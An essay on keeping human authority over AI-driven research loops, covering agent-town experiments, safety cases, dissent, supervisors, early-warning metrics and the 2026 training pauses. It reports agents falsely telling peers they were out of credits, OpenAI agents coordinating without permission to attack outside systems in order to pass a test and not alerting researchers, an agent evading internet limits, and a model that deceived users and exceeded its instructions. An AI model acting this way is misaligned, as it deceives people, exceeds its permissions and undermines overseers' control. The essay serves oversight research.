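The Claude town looks like a success for self-government except in the last column. Its agents repeatedly told one another that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when the town's records showed that they still had some. The 18 cases in that column exclude 11 deceptions that were part of declared experiments. The agents also cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals. Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85% as a sign of pro forma approval, although they note that participation was high. Ten copies of one model may agree for the same reason that similar reviewers miss the same faults. The mixed town voted more often and was close to gridlock.

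Decisions didn't always take effect, either. The mixed town's records listed a proposal for a new agent, Lux, as implemented, and the survivors published a letter welcoming Lux, but the agent never appeared.

Akkil and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the whole population as well as on the model. Their best evidence is that Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. The evidence that well-behaved agents behave worse among badly behaved ones is much weaker, since the Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions. The published figures come from one representative run of each town, with cheaper models instead of the companies' best. The general pattern held when the team repeated the runs.

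In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) started some of their agents with a blank constitution. Six agents played a game in which each received ten tokens a round and could put any number of them into a shared pool. The pool grew by half and was then divided equally. Each token contributed was worth 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.25 to the player who gave it, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each player gained by holding back. In one version, the agents proposed and voted on rules every ten rounds. In another, they had to follow a constitution that an AI-guided search had found beforehand by testing many candidates.

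The imposed constitution worked better, scoring 0.47 for stability against 0.38 for the agents' own rules. It told agents to contribute everything and to spend a token punishing anyone who didn't. Across 30 runs in three environments, no self-governing group proposed this kind of punishment. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a group is reluctant to impose sanctions on its own members. The result is slightly less striking because only the token game offered punishment as a separate action, and one of the agents' typical rules did mention a 5% penalty for low contributions, though their rules included no way to enforce it.

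Then the researchers changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter, from 60 tokens to 45 if everyone contributed. The imposed constitution still required full contributions and now scored lowest, at 0.48, while the self-governing groups adapted and scored 0.54. AI had produced both sets of rules, but the imposed constitution came from a search that used a measure people had chosen for the original game. Rules imposed from outside need someone to update them, and nobody ran the search again when the game changed.

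In all three studies, people built the institutions and the agents decided how to use them. The studies are therefore better evidence of how agents behave under a constitution than of whether they would set one up unprompted.

In a real incident in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission during a test and attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. According to the National Law Review, the agents were only trying to pass a test they expected to fail, and none of them alerted a researcher. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves in ways nobody planned and in effect exempt themselves from the rules, and that a company can't count on some agents to report others.

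The incident doesn't show that the systems had begun to govern themselves in any lasting way. They had no authority to set policy for OpenAI's other systems, and people contained them. Their goal of passing the test came from the task people had given them, so the incident is weak evidence that AI systems seek power for its own sake. It is much better evidence that a loop becomes dangerous when a system can influence how it is judged.

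### When the concern is strongest

A closed loop is most concerning when AI controls its own evaluation, acts faster than people can respond, has effects that are hard to reverse, and does work that would be disruptive to stop. These conditions make one another worse. For example, speed is more dangerous when effects are hard to reverse, because people have too little time to consider a step beforehand and can't easily undo it afterward.

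An agent that spends each night making a web shop's search page faster is an example of a low-risk loop. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, times the page and checks that the results are still correct. The agent might try 200 versions before morning, far more than an engineer could review, so it acts faster than people can respond. But if a bad version goes live at midnight, the worst outcome is probably nine hours of poor search results, and the engineer can restore the old version in a minute when she arrives. If she switches the agent off, the page stays as fast as it is.

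In a high-risk loop, an AI company's best model might train its successor, write and grade the safety tests, and then assign the successor to monitor all the company's other agents. A blind spot in the first model could affect both the training and the tests. The system might make thousands of decisions between human reviews. The company could delete a bad successor, but by then the successor might have written code, monitoring rules and training data that other systems depended on, and finding all of it could take months. Stopping the loop would halt most of the company's research while its rivals continued, and few of the staff might still know how to do the work themselves.

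Stix and colleagues list AI research as a high-stakes setting for AI, alongside the military and critical national infrastructure. No company has described a loop as closed as this one, but some of the conditions are already partly met. Claude models judge the work of other Claude models, some monitoring happens only after an agent has finished, and several companies are competing to release the next model first.

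## How can people keep authority over a loop they no longer run?

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that they were worried about how the company was monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which draws on messages The New York Times had seen.

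Those executives had the power to delay the tests and had heard a reason to do so. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can monitor or stop a system. An organisation has institutional control if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that the system should stop.

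### Permission to continue training

Companies in some dangerous industries have to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a similar requirement for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Under the proposal, a company would have to document why any such run on a frontier model is safe before continuing it. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes it harder to argue that a model is safe as rigorously as engineers can for aircraft or nuclear reactors.

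卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would decide whether to approve a training run. The training team writes a safety case. Another employee then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The board's safety committee can read the documents. If someone later discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company has to begin pausing every run that relied on that case.

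Under one rule, the run pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, so it doesn't continue unwatched. The rule could still become a formality if engineers clicked to acknowledge every alert out of habit.

The vetoes have a similar weakness. If AI drafts both the safety case and the dissent report, and all three leaders rely on those documents, they may all miss the same problem. They would be more independent if each examined a different part of the original evidence, such as the records of what agents did during training. But they would still work for a company that loses time whenever they say no. OpenAI tries to offset this by counting safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run.

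The guidelines cover only this stage of training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. For deployment, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model also needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to the public. The post says these decisions "may be" reviewed with the advisory group, so it is unclear how often the group sees them.

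### People who object

A dissent report is useful only if its author can be honest without risking her career. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without being punished.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. The researchers replied that they had acted within their roles and that their firing was terrifying for those who remained. OpenAI said it had found a significant breach of trust and had never fired anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends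 firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the case could discourage dissent either way, because other employees don't know exactly what is allowed. A written rule about what staff may show to outside reviewers, and through whom, would help both sides.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at about the same time. He argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that new rules alone would not fix the culture, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its practices. If Robinson is right, a company could follow every step of the safety-case procedure and still approve nearly everything, because the launch date determines how long each step can take.

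### Named owners and second approvals

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to answer for every consequential decision. Before anyone acts, a record would list who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether people could still stop or undo it. Afterwards, someone would add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary naming the accountable person but not the challengers, so that a junior employee could object safely.

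If something went wrong, reviewers would judge the decision's owner on how they made the decision, not on how it turned out. Owners judged on outcomes might avoid every risk, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The record of the decision is useless if it can't lead to any correction or penalty, or if staff add the objections after deciding.

The same idea applies to agents, which can keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, though they warn that the survey is rough and was run for a company that sells control tools. Like the automatic pause, an expiry date stops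 the agent if everyone forgets about it, but this safeguard fails if the owner renews many agents at once without reviewing them.

Some decisions should require approval from two people. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this rule for letting a system run faster than people can respond, because that decision gives away control and nobody may be able to reverse it in time. They base the rule on nuclear weapons controls, where two officers must turn separate keys at the same moment and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. In an AI company, the research director might hold one key and a safety director with a separate budget and manager the other. If both directors report to the executive who set the launch date, their judgements may not be independent.

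These proposals are untested in AI companies. The paper lists fifty older safeguards, from referees to bank capital rules, but says they are illustrations, not proof that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of its authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

### Models that never leave the company

A company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test models for scheming before such internal use, and that two bodies, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team, supervise that use. These bodies would enforce the company's safety policies through technical monitoring and human review. Selected staff and government agencies would receive a document describing the model's capabilities and safeguards before the company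 started using the model.

Access would be tiered by what each person needs and perhaps by security clearance. A researcher might be allowed to ask the model questions, while only a small team could let it launch training runs. The tiers would also have to cover AI systems that use other AI systems, since an agent can have privileged access too. But if the best model makes everyone much faster, every team can argue that it needs full access, and a board that grants each reasonable request could end up giving full access to everyone.

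Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, set out what companies should do at a minimum. Their paper came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at Chinese universities. By the time AI agents automate most internal research and engineering, developers should

- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe;
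- be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

By the time agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, developers should also

- rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge;
- have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical software.

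By the paper's definition, a company has reached the earlier threshold if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than dismissing half of its engineers and researchers. If halving the staff would halve the output, the company crosses the threshold once AI makes its staff more than twice as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in March 2026, so losing AI would cut their output by three-quarters and the company would already be past the threshold. The technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would leave their employers at or below it.

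Companies could dispute this for years, so it matters that Clymer and colleagues intended the thresholds as deadlines for preparation rather than triggers for action. They estimated that most of the safety practices would take more than two years to prepare.

Understanding is the easiest requirement to meet on paper without meeting it in practice. Clymer and colleagues say developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust that AI. A company could check its understanding by asking the people who sign a safety case to explain, without help from AI, how the model was trained and which test would have revealed a problem.

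### Outsiders who can look and outsiders who can stop

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. On 9 October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors, according to Financial Express.

Amodei compared the idea to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that it lacks three things that make bank supervision work. The bank doesn't choose whether to pay its supervisor. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order. As a last resort, the supervisor can intervene directly, for instance by freezing a product. An evaluator with a desk and permission to publish can tell the public about a dangerous training run but can't prevent it.

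How much evidence an outside study can make public depends on its terms of access. In its study of Anthropic, METR couldn't show the public much of the evidence behind its conclusions because of Anthropic's redactions.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a shared fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own supervisors. A supervisor could halt any action on a short, published list, which might include starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, or letting agents work outside a sandbox. The company's chief executive could not dismiss the supervisor.

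A supervisor with real powers can still fail to use them. Before Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss financial regulator had expressed concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. AI supervisors would face an additional problem, because the people who can understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a waiting period before supervisors can take jobs at a company they have supervised, and a public record of every limit on supervisors' access. They also want supervisors to record decisions not to act, which would make unused powers easier to notice.

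### Early signs of a handover

Four of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose would be especially useful for noticing, before anything goes badly wrong, that authority is moving to AI.

The company would attach a survey to the approval of each major decision to record what AI contributed, such as some analysis or a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. Time-tracking software would show how many hours researchers spend reviewing AI's work. A permission list would record which actions agents may take with different levels of approval, including none. The company would also check random samples of AI-written code and analyses for defects, noting how serious each defect was, what kind of review the work had received and when someone found it.

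In this invented series, a company reports all four for a year.

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major decisions that adopt AI's recommendation almost unchanged | 10% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Researchers' time spent reviewing AI's work | 20% | 22% | 17% | 11% |
| Significant actions agents may take without approval | 6 | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Serious defects that escaped review, per 1,000 outputs | 10 | 10 | 14 | 22 |

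Until June, the figures are consistent with a company delegating more without losing control. Agents have more freedom, but staff spend slightly more time checking them, and no more defects escape than before.

From July, the simplest explanation for all four rows is that the oversight gap is widening, though each row still has an innocent explanation on its own. Managers may adopt AI's recommendations because they are good, and extend permissions because agents have become reliable. Staff may need less time because their review tools have improved, and the company may find more defects because it is looking harder. But these explanations don't fit together well, because more reliable agents and better review tools should reduce the number of defects that escape, and a more thorough search would usually take more staff time.

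The company should act in the autumn without waiting for the year's results. It knows immediately how long its permission list is, but people may not discover a defect until months after the work went into use, so the final count of 22 defects will probably rise. The company could decide in advance to freeze the list whenever review time falls and defects rise in the same quarter.

To protect their reputations, staff may understate AI's role in their decisions. Chan and colleagues expect companies to consider this information highly sensitive, so they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting. Surveys, time records and permission lists are the most practical methods to start with, while tracing defects takes the most work.

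None of these measures shows whether reviews keep pace with each new generation of models. To measure this, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing how long each model takes to build and how long an independent team takes to complete a predefined review. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 6 weeks and its one review team needs 10 weeks for each. The team finishes reviewing the fifth model in week 56, when the company has already built four newer ones. A long review isn't necessarily a good one, and no particular ratio between the two times is safe. It matters more whether unresolved findings about one model are piling up while the company builds the next, so the company should publish a rule about what it must resolve before it continues.

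### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on frontier models in 2026, which gives some evidence about whether people can still stop the loop.

| Decision | Trigger | Scope | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face incident, and early signs that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run also went on hold | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
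| OpenAI, September | An agent got around internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Open-ended |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users more than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions | Release of that model | Cancelled |
| Anthropic, reported on 1 December | Anthropic says no safety incident prompted it | Initial training of new advanced models | Six weeks |

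Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the August pause. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet, then assessed each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI continued smaller training runs so it could test its safeguards. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes The Wall Street Journal on the two September decisions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the Anthropic delay.

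These were real stops, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively. OpenAI also seems to have lowered its threshold for pausing. In August it paused after its agents had broken into another company, but in September one agent's contact with a chatbot was enough. The company was under much more public pressure by then, so it's hard to know whether it would have paused over an incident that outsiders were unlikely to hear about.

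In every case, the company that built the models decided to pause. OpenAI's statements don't attribute the August pause to any one person ("we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling"), so it would fail the test of a named owner. DT Next reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. The August pause also came after the harm, although employees had warned executives months earlier. The pauses therefore show that a company's leaders can still stop training when they want to, but provide much less evidence that anyone else could make them stop.

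OpenAI's rules for smaller stops have become more specific. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security. This is a better default than letting the agent continue until somebody proves it is dangerous, but the agent could still act for an hour before the pause.

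### Stopping alone and stopping together

A company that pauses alone bears the cost while its rivals catch up. An example with invented figures shows why two companies might both continue even though each would prefer that both pause. If both pause, each loses $1 billion in delayed sales. If both continue, each can expect to lose $3 billion from accidents. If only one pauses, it loses $5 billion as customers leave, while the other gains $2 billion. Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and each can expect to lose $3 billion instead of $1 billion.

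An agreement with a $4 billion penalty for cheating could change this, but only if cheats are likely to be caught. If the probability of detection is q, a company that secretly continues while its rival pauses can expect a payoff of 2 − 4q billion dollars. Pausing would lose it $1 billion, so cheating is the worse choice only if q is above 75%. With a $10 billion penalty, q would only have to be above 30%. A joint slowdown therefore depends on verification, and weaker verification requires larger penalties.

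At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom, companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each capability threshold, and could adjust the limits as safety techniques improved. OpenAI argued that common standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind. The proposal did not specify who would enforce the limits.

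It also has a measurement problem. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. In the example above, that would mean a low q.

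Rivals have verified agreements before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. But missiles are easier to count than improvements to an algorithm, and a slowdown among a few American companies wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an agreement should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, which would protect the first to join. The agreement might still fail, since a company ordered to abandon years of work could withdraw or move the work abroad.

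Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could make safeguards easier to compare, but it could also let the largest companies write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Mediafax names the Trump administration and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the opponents of a slowdown.

### What the law requires

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could be interpreted to include a company's internal use of its own AI, and some definitions mention internal use explicitly. Courts and regulators might still read the texts more narrowly.

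California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of these risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how the company meets this law and the EU's rules, covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and fines, and companies don't need a state official's approval to start a training run.

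New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, so officials there too would mostly learn what a company had decided or what had gone wrong.

The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. An auditor is also weaker than the supervisor Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, because an audit comes after the training run and can't stop it.

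The EU AI Act contains the most explicit duty of human oversight. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that decide on public benefits or job applications, and generally not to the agents an AI company uses for research. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its decisions and stop it. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. Once they apply, an agency like the one that misread overdue wages will need staff who can reverse the system's decisions, but whether they do will still depend on someone having time to check the payslips.
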